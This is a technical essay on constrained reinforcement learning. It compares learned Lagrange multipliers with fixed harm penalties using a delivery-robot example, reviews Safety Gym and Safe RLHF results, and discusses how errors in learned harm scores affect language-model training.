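Whenever a multiplier rises, the agent is causing more harm than its budget allows. In a simulator this hardly matters, because no real pedestrians have to step aside and the company can judge the robot by its final policy. On a real pavement, every training trip affects people. Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most successes of reinforcement learning had relied on simulators, where agents can try anything without real consequences. They expected more training to move into the real world, partly because people's reactions to an AI system are hard to simulate.

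An agent can do a lot of harm while it learns, even if it never exceeds its budget. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000. A robot that stayed exactly at that limit would take 250,000 unsafe steps during training.

### The overrun behind a rising multiplier

Because the ordinary multiplier keeps a running total of the overrun, its rise from any starting value $\lambda_0$ shows how much overrun there has been. After $T$ updates,

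$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_t)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta}.
$$

The two sides are equal if the floor at zero never stops the multiplier from falling. When the multiplier is at zero, staying under budget lowers the left side but not the right, so a long harmless period doesn't allow the agent to do more harm later.

If the delivery robot's multiplier starts at zero and the dual step size is 0.3, the multiplier eventually cycles between 0.9 and 1.5, so the robot's total overrun stays between 3 and 5 units. If the multiplier starts at 1.2, the robot takes the slow route first, and its total overrun never exceeds 1 unit. These figures assume one trip per update. With 100 trips per update, the overruns would be 100 times as large.

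In general, the agent does about $(\lambda^*-\lambda_0)/\eta$ units of harm above the budget while the multiplier climbs to the right value, $\lambda^*$. For the robot, that is about 10 units with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and about 100 with 0.01. A smaller step narrows the multiplier's later swings, but the robot does more harm to people on the pavement before the multiplier reaches $\lambda^*$.

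This harm is proportional to the gap between the multiplier's starting value and the right weight, so a good first guess reduces it. The company could train the robot in a simulator and use the value the multiplier reached there as its starting value on the pavement. If the simulator gave 0.8 and the right value was 1, then at a step size of 0.1 the robot would cause 2 units of this harm, instead of the 10 it would cause if the multiplier started at 0.

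The company can also calculate a starting value that isn't too low, if it knows one policy $\bar\pi$ that stays below the budget. At the right multiplier, no policy scores higher on the Lagrangian than the best policy within the budget, $\pi^*$. Comparing the two policies gives

$$
\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\bar\pi)}{d-J_C(\bar\pi)} .
$$

The slow route earns 7 and is 1 unit under budget, and no policy can earn more than 10, so the right multiplier is at most 3. If the multiplier started at 3 with a step size of 0.1, the robot would take the slow route about 20 times before the multiplier fell to 1. It would avoid the early overrun but lose about 20 units of reward. Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, use a bound of this kind to cap the multiplier. They suggest first finding out how far under budget the agent can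 get, by solving a problem in which it ignores its task and only tries to satisfy the constraint.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) gave an ordinary multiplier a high starting value of 1,000 in two simple tasks. The agent kept within its limit, but its return could suffer substantially. They also argue that caution at the start isn't enough, because an agent may later discover a behaviour that requires a higher weight. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With an ordinary multiplier, it roughly kept to its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and its harm rose sharply. If the delivery robot discovered late in training that the fast route could earn 16, the right multiplier would rise from 1 to 3. At a step size of 0.1, the robot would do another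 20 units of harm above its limit while the multiplier climbed, however carefully the company had chosen the starting value.

### Overruns that cancel out

In 300 updates starting from zero, the robot with a step size of 0.3 takes the fast route 101 times, going 2 units over budget each time. Its overrun by the total above is only 3 units, because the 199 slow trips offset almost all of that harm. Researchers call this error cancellation.

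Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, use a stricter measure that counts only the overruns:

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_t)-d\big).
$$

By this measure the robot's overrun is 202 units. Starting the multiplier at 1.2 would lower it only to 200, because a good starting value prevents the early overruns but not the ones that recur in every cycle.

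Many published guarantees use the more lenient measure. Jain and colleagues add up all the differences before taking the positive part, so harm below the limit offsets harm above it. They prove that the average violation, measured this way, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Yu and colleagues' guarantee for an agent that tracks its accumulated overrun allows the same offsetting.

Müller and colleagues object that driving too cautiously on the next run doesn't make up for crashing a car into a wall. They are right about crashes, but their stricter measure still averages harm within each policy. A robot that randomly takes the fast route one time in three has an expected harm of exactly 2, so it gets a perfect score even though a third of its trips cause 4 units. People on the pavement could hardly tell this robot from the one whose policies cycle if there were one trip per update, but they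 certainly could with 1,000, because the cycling robot would crowd them for 1,000 trips in a row.

To keep overruns low by the stricter measure, the latest policy has to settle. Müller and colleagues achieve this with two small changes to the ordinary method. The agent earns a bonus of $\tau$ times the randomness (entropy) of its policy, and the multiplier shrinks slightly at every update:

$$
\lambda\leftarrow(1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda+\eta\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),
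$$

with a floor at zero and a cap. The bonus makes the robot shift gradually from one route to the other as the multiplier passes 1, so there is a single best policy at each value. The shrinkage introduces a small error. The multiplier can stay constant only if the overrun equals $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau=0.1$, the robot would therefore settle at about 2.1 units of harm per trip, 0.1 over its budget, instead of going 2 units over on every third trip.

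For problems with finitely many states and actions, Müller and colleagues prove that the stricter total grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ runs. The share of runs that exceed the limit by any given amount therefore shrinks to zero, which an ordinary multiplier doesn't guarantee. But the bound is very weak, because halving the average overrun it allows would take more than 10,000 times as many runs, compared with four times as many for a bound of $\sqrt K$. Later that year, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reached the $\sqrt K$ rate, mainly by changing how the multiplier updates.

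Müller and colleagues also simulated a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per run. The ordinary method kept swinging over its limit for as long as it ran, while the modified method's swings died down. Changing the ordinary method's learning rate affected how often it swung but not how far. They tuned the simulation's settings by hand because the settings from the proof would have needed many runs to show a benefit.

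### Recomputing the weight at every update

Another way to avoid the long climb is to calculate the weight afresh at each update, as Achiam and colleagues do in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO estimates how reward and harm would change if the policy changed slightly. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among nearby policies whose estimated harm is within the budget. Solving this problem also gives the weight, so the weight doesn't depend on past overruns. If no nearby policy is within the budget, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce harm.

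Suppose the delivery robot starts on the slow route and can change its share of fast trips by at most 0.1 per update. CPO raises the share to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with a multiplier of zero. Another full step would exceed the budget, so the multiplier becomes positive and the robot stops at one third, without ever having gone over budget. If it starts on the fast route instead, it needs seven updates to come down to one third and exceeds the budget by a total of 7.7 units.

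The robot's harm is a straight line in its share of fast trips, so the local estimate is exact. In most problems it isn't, and the guarantee for CPO allows for the error:

$$
J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.
$$

$\delta$ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future harm, across all states, from taking one action under the new policy and then following the old one. With the common settings $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound permits an overrun of 140 units, yet an agent that did 1 unit of harm at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100. Smaller steps reduce the permitted overrun, but at these settings the bound guarantees almost nothing.

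Achiam and colleagues describe a version of CPO that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one was, but they didn't use it because its steps would be too small. Even without it, CPO kept harm close to the limit throughout training in their simulated tasks, while the ordinary multiplier often corrected too little or too much. To make overruns less likely, they usually added a safety margin to the harm cost, based on the predicted probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state.

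### What the Safety Gym results show

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on harder problems and reached the opposite conclusion. They used Safety Gym, a set of 18 environments with hazards. In each one, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. There are three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged machine) and two levels of difficulty for each task, and the layout changes on every run. Each unsafe step counts as 1 unit of harm. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm with three random seeds per environment and compared its results with those of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored harm. The table gives each result as a percentage of PPO's.

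| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |

Return is the task score at the end of training, and violation is the harm above the limit at that point. PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a learned multiplier, had 2.6% of PPO's violation but only 24% of its return. The cost rate is the average harm per step over all of training, including harm within the limit. By this measure, PPO-Lagrangian did about a quarter as much harm while learning as PPO.

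CPO kept much more of the return but also 59% of the overrun. Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in its local estimates. The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian is the most informative because CPO is itself a constrained form of TRPO. Although TRPO-Lagrangian uses an ordinary multiplier and has no guarantee for individual updates, it did less than half as much harm during training as CPO.

Averages over all the environments hide some failures. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of zero, and CPO's violation was slightly higher than PPO's, at 106.5%. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that errors can cancel out in the cost rate, so a run with large swings in harm can have the same rate as a steady one. They tuned the algorithms by hand and caution that the results may not reflect any algorithm's best performance.

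Final results have improved since then. In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues ran newer versions of four navigation tasks, again with a limit of 25, and averaged the results over the last fifth of training. Their own method, CSPO, adjusts its correction to how steeply harm changes.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: return, harm | CPO: return, harm | CSPO: return, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 21.78, 22.0 | 22.58, 26.9 | 23.79, 23.7 |
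| Car, goal | 27.70, 26.8 | 26.67, 27.4 | 27.11, 24.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 9.05, 24.1 | 7.02, 25.0 | 10.15, 24.4 |
| Car, buttons | 0.52, 25.8 | 0.85, 33.3 | 0.70, 23.4 |

CPO now comes close to the limit in three of the four tasks, and CSPO meets it in all four, but overruns during training remain common. On the point robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian went over the limit about 112 times and CSPO about 66 times. PPO-Lagrangian took an average of 7.1 rounds of training (20,000 steps each) to get back within the limit, while CSPO took 3.1. CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian in all nine of the study's tasks, including five in which robots learn to move without going too fast, but it went over the limit less often in only seven.

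Some of these overruns are probably small. An agent that uses its whole budget has an average harm at the limit, so about half of its measurements will exceed the limit by chance.

### Aiming below the budget

A designer can leave room for such errors by training the agent against a tighter budget, $d-\kappa$, while still judging it by $d$. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a suitable $\kappa$ removes the violation entirely, in one sense. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, some policy that stays at least $\varphi$ below the limit, and a simulator that can give the learner the outcome of any action in any state.

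Tightening the budget by $\kappa$ reduces the reward by at most $\kappa/\varphi$, if rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\kappa$ is no more than half of $\varphi$. The tighter budget can be met by using the safe policy in a share $\kappa/\varphi$ of runs and the best policy for the original budget in the rest. The limit on expected harm is lower by $\varphi$ in the runs that use the safe policy, so the average falls by $\kappa$. Reward falls only in those runs, and by at most 1 in each. For the robot, lowering the budget from 2 to 1.9 reduces the reward from 8 to 7.9 per trip. The possible loss is larger when the budget is close to the lowest achievable harm, because $\varphi$ is then small.

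More data allows a smaller margin. Bai and colleagues' method needs four times as many samples to halve the loss in reward, whereas the best earlier method without violations needed 32 times as many. They also tested it on a simulated queue with room for five customers and two limits to meet. On average over 200 simulations, the version with a tighter budget was safely within both limits and earned a similar reward to the ordinary version.

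"Zero violation" means that the final policy stays within the limit only on average over possible training runs, so an individual run may still produce a policy that exceeds it. The theorem does not limit harm during training, and a learner that must be free to try any action in any state could not safely train on a pavement.

With an ordinary multiplier, a tighter budget can gradually make up for early overruns. Measured against the original budget, the total becomes

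$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\pi_t)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta}-\kappa T .
$$

With $\kappa=0.1$, a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, the robot's multiplier never rises much above 1.2. Its total overrun is therefore zero or less after about 120 trips, though it gives up about 12 units of reward. This is still error cancellation, since staying under the limit on later trips doesn't help the people the robot crowded on the first few. Müller and colleagues point out that a small margin also helps by the stricter measure when the latest policy settles, because their method can then keep most runs strictly within the limit instead of slightly above it.

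### Starting from a safe policy

Without further assumptions, no learner can be guaranteed to stay within its harm limit while exploring an unknown problem, because an action's harm is unknown until somebody has tried it. This guarantee becomes possible if the learner has a known safe policy and there is a ceiling on how much harm an untested action can do.

Suppose the company knows that the slow route causes 1 unit of harm and that no route could cause more than 11. If the robot tries an unknown route on one trip in ten, its expected harm per trip is at most $0.9\times1+0.1\times11=2$. The robot can therefore explore within its budget from the first trip and try the new route more often once it has measured the harm. Because the budget limits only average harm, one of those early trips may still cause 11 units.

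Starting from a safe policy does little to limit harm if an ordinary primal-dual learner's multiplier starts at zero. With no penalty on harm, the robot would leave the slow route as soon as it learned that the fast one earned more reward. The method also has to limit each policy update, as CPO does, or start with a high enough multiplier.

Milosevic and colleagues published a newer method of this kind, C-TRPO, in 2025. As Belouadah and colleagues describe it, C-TRPO starts from a safe policy and limits how far each update may move. The distance measure takes estimated harm into account, so every policy within the limit should be safe. If the current policy is unsafe anyway, C-TRPO works only on reducing harm until the policy is safe again.

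In the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, C-TRPO finished with harm between 15.3 and 23.2 in the five tasks that limit speed, below the limit of 25. In the navigation tasks, it finished within the limit in the point robot's goal task, at 24.8, but exceeded it in the other three, at 28.3, 28.9 and 34.8. This is plausibly because an untrained robot can't yet run fast enough to break a speed limit but can easily wander into a hazard. C-TRPO works by keeping the agent safe, so it helps less when the agent starts out unsafe. A delivery company is better placed because it can start with the slow route or a human operator.

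### Training harm under a fixed weight

An agent with a fixed weight still has to explore. If the delivery robot doesn't know which route is crowded, it has to try both, and ten trial trips on the fast route cause 40 units of harm whether the weight is fixed or learned. Ray and colleagues add that standard learners that don't store past experience have to keep meeting unsafe events to learn about them. This applies under either approach. They regard agents with a memory or a model of the world as a promising alternative.

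Once the robot knows the routes, a fixed weight of 1.5 prevents any further overrun, but the designer has to find a suitable weight first. If a training run lasts 100 trips and the designer first tries a weight of 0.5, the robot takes the fast route every time and goes 200 units over budget. With a multiplier that starts at zero and has a step size of 0.1, the robot goes over by only about 10 to 12 units over the same 100 trips.

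A designer can easily choose a wrong weight. In the circle task with the four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues found that a fixed weight of 1 led to massive harm, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. A careful designer would start with high weights and work down, so that the harmful runs came last, and would stop any run as soon as its harm passed the limit. The designer could then raise the weight again, which a multiplier does automatically.

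A fixed weight therefore protects people during training only if it is high enough from the first trip, and a designer can start a multiplier at the same value. If the robot's multiplier starts at 1.5 with a step size of 0.1, the robot takes the slow route for the first five trips, as it would under the fixed weight. The multiplier then settles into a narrow band around 1, and the total overrun never rises above zero. Each later fast trip still counts by the stricter measure.

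## Whether learned multipliers beat well-chosen fixed weights in experiments

Finding a good fixed weight for a robot controlled by a neural network takes repeated training, and many published comparisons try only a few weights. If a learned multiplier does better, that may be because none of those weights was good.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave fixed weights a much better chance. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four, a simple point robot has to complete an objective while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a legged robot runs forward as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. For each task they trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per weight. They then set two harm limits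 per task and compared three ways of meeting them: a fixed weight chosen from the first runs, an ordinary multiplier (the gradient rule), and a PID multiplier. The study took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

### Tracing the frontier

Each fixed weight gives one point, the average return and average harm over the last 5% of training. The 25 points estimate the reward-harm frontier, and its slope, the return gained per extra unit of harm, is the implied weight on harm. In the circle task, the frontier is steep up to about 20 units of harm and nearly flat after that, so a limit of 10 reduces return a lot and a limit of 100 reduces it very little. In the button task, the slope is about the same everywhere. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, the frontier is steep below 25 units, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300.

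The hopper's measured curve can't be the true frontier, because mixing a cautious policy with a fast one would beat its points around 300. The curve shows what the training algorithm found, after some smoothing.

### How the best fixed weight did

The table gives four of the 16 combinations of task and limit.

| Task | Harm limit | Fixed weight: return, harm | Ordinary multiplier: return, harm | PID multiplier: return, harm |
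|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 10 | 5.80, 8.49 | 6.62, 9.06 | 22.34, 27.47 |
| Point robot, circle | 25 | 45.16, 4.75 | 41.80, 19.94 | 46.10, 23.37 |
| Two-legged walker | 25 | 2,669, 2.96 | 3,128, 22.64 | 3,132, 29.82 |
| Half-cheetah | 400 | 4,089, 283.8 | 2,940, 315.4 | 3,366, 387.0 |

In the goal task, PID earned by far the highest reward, but its harm was nearly three times the limit. Its multiplier probably rose too slowly. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting for PID, with gains of 0.0001. At one update per 20,000 steps, an overrun of 17 units would raise the multiplier from 1 to only about 4 by the end of training, below the matching fixed weight of 4.67.

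Among the methods that stayed within the limit on average, the ordinary multiplier earned the most reward in seven combinations, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining combination, all three exceeded the limit on average. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best, and that the best one can change with the limit even within the same task.

I wouldn't be the only reader to distrust a ranking like this, given how much the seeds vary.

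The fixed weight for half-cheetah has the best average in its row, but its harm of 284 has a standard deviation of 428. In the goal task, two of the three methods exceeded the limit of 25 by about half a unit, less than the usual difference between seeds.

Each method's distance from the limit is more informative than its ranking. In the 12 combinations with a limit of 10 or 25, the ordinary multiplier finished within 3 units of the limit 11 times, while the fixed weight and PID each did so four times. The ordinary multiplier was clearly better for a designer who wants harm to end up close to a chosen level.

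The winning method can still be worse for the people who bear the harm. In the circle task with a limit of 25, PID counts as the winner because it earned 0.94 more return than the fixed weight. It also did 18.6 more units of harm, so it gained only about 0.05 in return for each extra unit of harm. A designer who saw any value in reducing harm below the limit would probably pick the fixed weight.

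The fixed weights took far more work to find. Each task needed 250 runs (25 weights with ten seeds each), although a designer who repeatedly halved the range would need many fewer. The chosen weights ran from 0.07 to 7.95, so a weight that suits one task and limit may be useless for another. The lowest weight, for the hopper with a limit of 400, lies outside the range that Spoor and colleagues had swept. With that weight, the hopper exceeded its limit, reaching 429.

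Their fixed weight also differs from a caring coefficient, which holds constant how much reward the agent would give up to avoid a unit of harm. With their weight, that amount can change during training, because they rescale the harm part of each policy update, as Stooke and colleagues did. A weight of 2 means that harm affects the update twice as strongly as reward does, however large either is.

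### An earlier comparison with four weights

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) made an early and influential case for the learned multiplier. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, a limit meant to make the motors last longer. They compared a learned multiplier with fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table compares the multiplier with whichever fixed penalty achieved the highest reward within the limit.

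| Robot | Best fixed penalty: torque, reward | Learned multiplier: torque, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | none within the limit | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

The learned multiplier did much better for the swimmer, and it was the only method to keep the humanoid within its limit. It earned far more reward for the half-cheetah, but slightly exceeded the limit there and for the walker and the hopper. It did badly on the walker, which met the limit when trained with no penalty. The learned multiplier earned over 80% less reward than that unpenalized version.

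For the swimmer, a weight of 0.1 was too weak and a weight of 100 was far too strong. Many values in that thousandfold range were not tested, so the results are little evidence of how a well-chosen weight would perform.

Tessler and colleagues also give a reason why even the right weight might fail if it applies from the start of training. Early on, the agent hasn't learned to earn any reward, so a large penalty may teach it to do nothing, and it may never recover. A multiplier that starts at zero lets it learn the task first. This conflicts with the advice to start the multiplier high to protect people during training, unless the robot first learns the task in a simulator.

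### Language models and a learned harm score

The largest recent use of these methods is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on those predictions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the version with a limit on harm as

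$$
\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d .
$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt and $y$ is the answer. $r$ is a learned score for helpfulness, and $c$ is a learned score for harm. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

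That penalty removes the ties that made a fixed weight fail for the delivery robot. For a given weight $\lambda$ on harm, exactly one policy is best:

$$
\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).
$$

Suppose the robot starts out taking each route half the time and is subject to a penalty of this kind with $\beta=1$. The ratio of fast trips to slow ones is then $e^{3-3\lambda}$. A weight of about 1.23 makes this ratio one half, so one trip in three is fast. A designer who fixed the weight at that value would get exactly the behaviour that the budget produces. In principle, then, a language model trained with the right fixed weight should match one trained under a binding budget, and any difference in an experiment must come from the choice of weight or from the course of training.

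*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to bring constrained reinforcement learning into RLHF. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model and a cost model. A cost score above zero means the answer is harmful. They first set a limit on the cost score of every answer, but found that hard to guarantee and limited the average score instead. Under an average limit of zero, nine answers scoring −3 can offset one scoring 20.

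Their multiplier follows a slightly different rule from the usual one:

$$
\ln\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),
$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost scores. The multiplier can never reach zero, so some weight on harm always remains. But for small steps its change is roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$. A multiplier that has fallen to 0.1 reacts about 100 times more slowly than one at 1, which could matter if the model picks up a new harmful habit late in training.

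"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" applied its method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier can't be credited with all of this improvement, because other things changed too. Each round used newly collected preference data, the second and third added prompts from researchers who had tried to provoke harmful answers, and the limit on the average harm score dropped from 0 to −3 after the first round.

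A separate experiment compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved on Alpaca-7B less than the learned multiplier did, with GPT-4 as the judge. Dai and colleagues attribute the multiplier's advantage to its ability to fall once the model is safe enough.

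This is better evidence than the four penalties tested in 2018, because the grid is finer around the useful values. It still can't show whether any benefit comes from changing the weight during training or from finding a better weight. A useful control would retrain the model from scratch with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value. If that run did as well, the multiplier would only be a convenient way to find a weight.

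### Limits on the reward itself

Training a model too hard on a learned helpfulness score can also do damage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the score keeps rising while the quality people actually want levels off or falls. In a 2023 paper other than the one on ReLOAD, Moskovitz and other colleagues proposed limiting each component of the reward at the point where this pattern begins.

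*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the idea with a single reward model. The method first trains models to maximise the score without restraint and checks them against a more trusted measure of quality to find the score at which quality starts to fall. It then trains a model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to its starting point, with a Lagrange multiplier controlling the balance.

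The limit here is clearly justified, because a higher score past that point no longer means a better result. But finding the limit takes extra training runs and a trusted measure, so the designer still has to search for a setting, now a limit rather than a weight. The designer could also use that measure to choose among fixed weights.

### A return to fixed penalties

Several later methods keep the learned multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses it for models that handle images as well as text, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several requirements at once with an optimistic update like ReLOAD's. Others use fixed multipliers. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, starts from a Lagrangian to design its reward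 but states that it doesn't solve a constrained problem, so a method described as Lagrangian may not enforce a limit.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for a fixed penalty on safety grounds. They object that a learned multiplier makes training unstable and guarantees safety only on average over the course of training. Their objective is

$$
\max_\pi\;J_R(\pi)-w\,\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big),
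$$

with $w$ fixed. The budget is still there, because the penalty applies only to average harm above $d$. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties of this kind from their case against fixed weights.

Like the yearly penalty on harm beyond 600 units, this penalty works for the delivery robot with any weight above 1, the weight implied by the budget. Pandit and colleagues prove that the overrun is at most $\epsilon$ if $w\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and rewards are never negative. To keep the robot's overrun to at most 0.1, this formula gives a weight of 100, about 100 times what the robot needs.

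The weight on harm is $w$ when a batch's average harm is above the limit and zero otherwise. Near the limit, the weight switches between these values, and its average over many batches can settle between them. This fixed penalty therefore does some of the adjusting that a learned multiplier does, but it doesn't take past overruns into account.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They tested the two changes separately, with human judges.

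| Harm score | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF's cost model | fixed penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | fixed penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty did better with either score, by 6.3 points with the old one and 18.3 with the new one. Changing the score made a larger difference, of 11.3 or 23.3 points. A multiplier may also be able to do better than the third row shows, because the new score runs only from 0 to 1, while the old one ranges over several units. Overruns are therefore smaller, and a multiplier with the same step size would adjust more slowly.

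The penalty still needs tuning, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right value depends on the task. With a fixed weight of 30, every answer scored as safe, but many were much less helpful. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many answers remained unsafe when responding to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. They interpret this as a weakness of varying the weight, though the fixed weight was also at least three times as large.

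The closest comparison for language-model agents that act over many steps is still the one by Lamb and colleagues, who set limits on computing resources rather than harm.

### When the harm score is wrong

All these methods control a score, which may be a poor measure of harm. Pandit and colleagues ran Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled answers. It correctly marked all 534 unsafe answers as unsafe, but it also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. Dai and colleagues had measured accuracies of about 85% to 96% for their own cost models, so differences in the labels or the cut-off may explain part of the gap. One cause of the errors is that the model is trained on comparisons. When annotators rank two harmless answers, the model has to give one of them a higher harm score, and enough of these rankings can push a safe answer's score above the cut-off. A budget on such a score would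 mostly teach the language model to avoid harmless answers that look harmful.

Undercounting harm is worse than overcounting it. If the delivery robot's camera misses half the people on the fast route, it records 2 units of harm instead of 4. Under a budget of 2, the robot then takes the fast route every time. The company sees a budget met exactly and a multiplier of zero, while people on the pavement bear twice the permitted harm. A fixed weight of 1.5 also fails, because with the faulty camera the robot prefers the slow route only at weights above 3.

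Training also favours answers with such errors. In the formula for the best language model, a harmful answer whose harm score is too low by $e$ becomes $\exp(\lambda e/\beta)$ times as likely, relative to other answers, as it would be with a correct score. With $\lambda=1$ and $e=1$, this factor is about 7 when $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar general result for rewards, where the effect of an imperfect score grows exponentially as the penalty for drifting gets smaller. A larger weight on harm magnifies errors in the harm score in the same way, whether a designer chose the weight or a multiplier reached it during training. A budget has the advantage that the pressure to lower the harm score eases once the score is within the limit. Either way, somebody has to check the finished model against human judgements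 that were not used in its training.

### Experiments without bystanders

Most of these experiments measure harm that affects no one in particular, such as a point robot touching a hazard, a walker exceeding a speed limit, or a swimmer wearing out its motors. Harmful answers from a language model can hurt real people, but the training uses only a score for the text. None of these tests includes another agent with its own goals, who might lose a little from one action and a lot from another.

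Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did include such agents, and their results are the most relevant to caring for bystanders. But they varied only the caring coefficient and never trained with a budget. Craft-World would be a good place to compare the two methods. The harm cost would be the second agent's loss of expected return. An experiment could compare a learner that has a budget on that loss with learners trained across a full range of caring coefficients, and evaluate both by the second agent's actual return.
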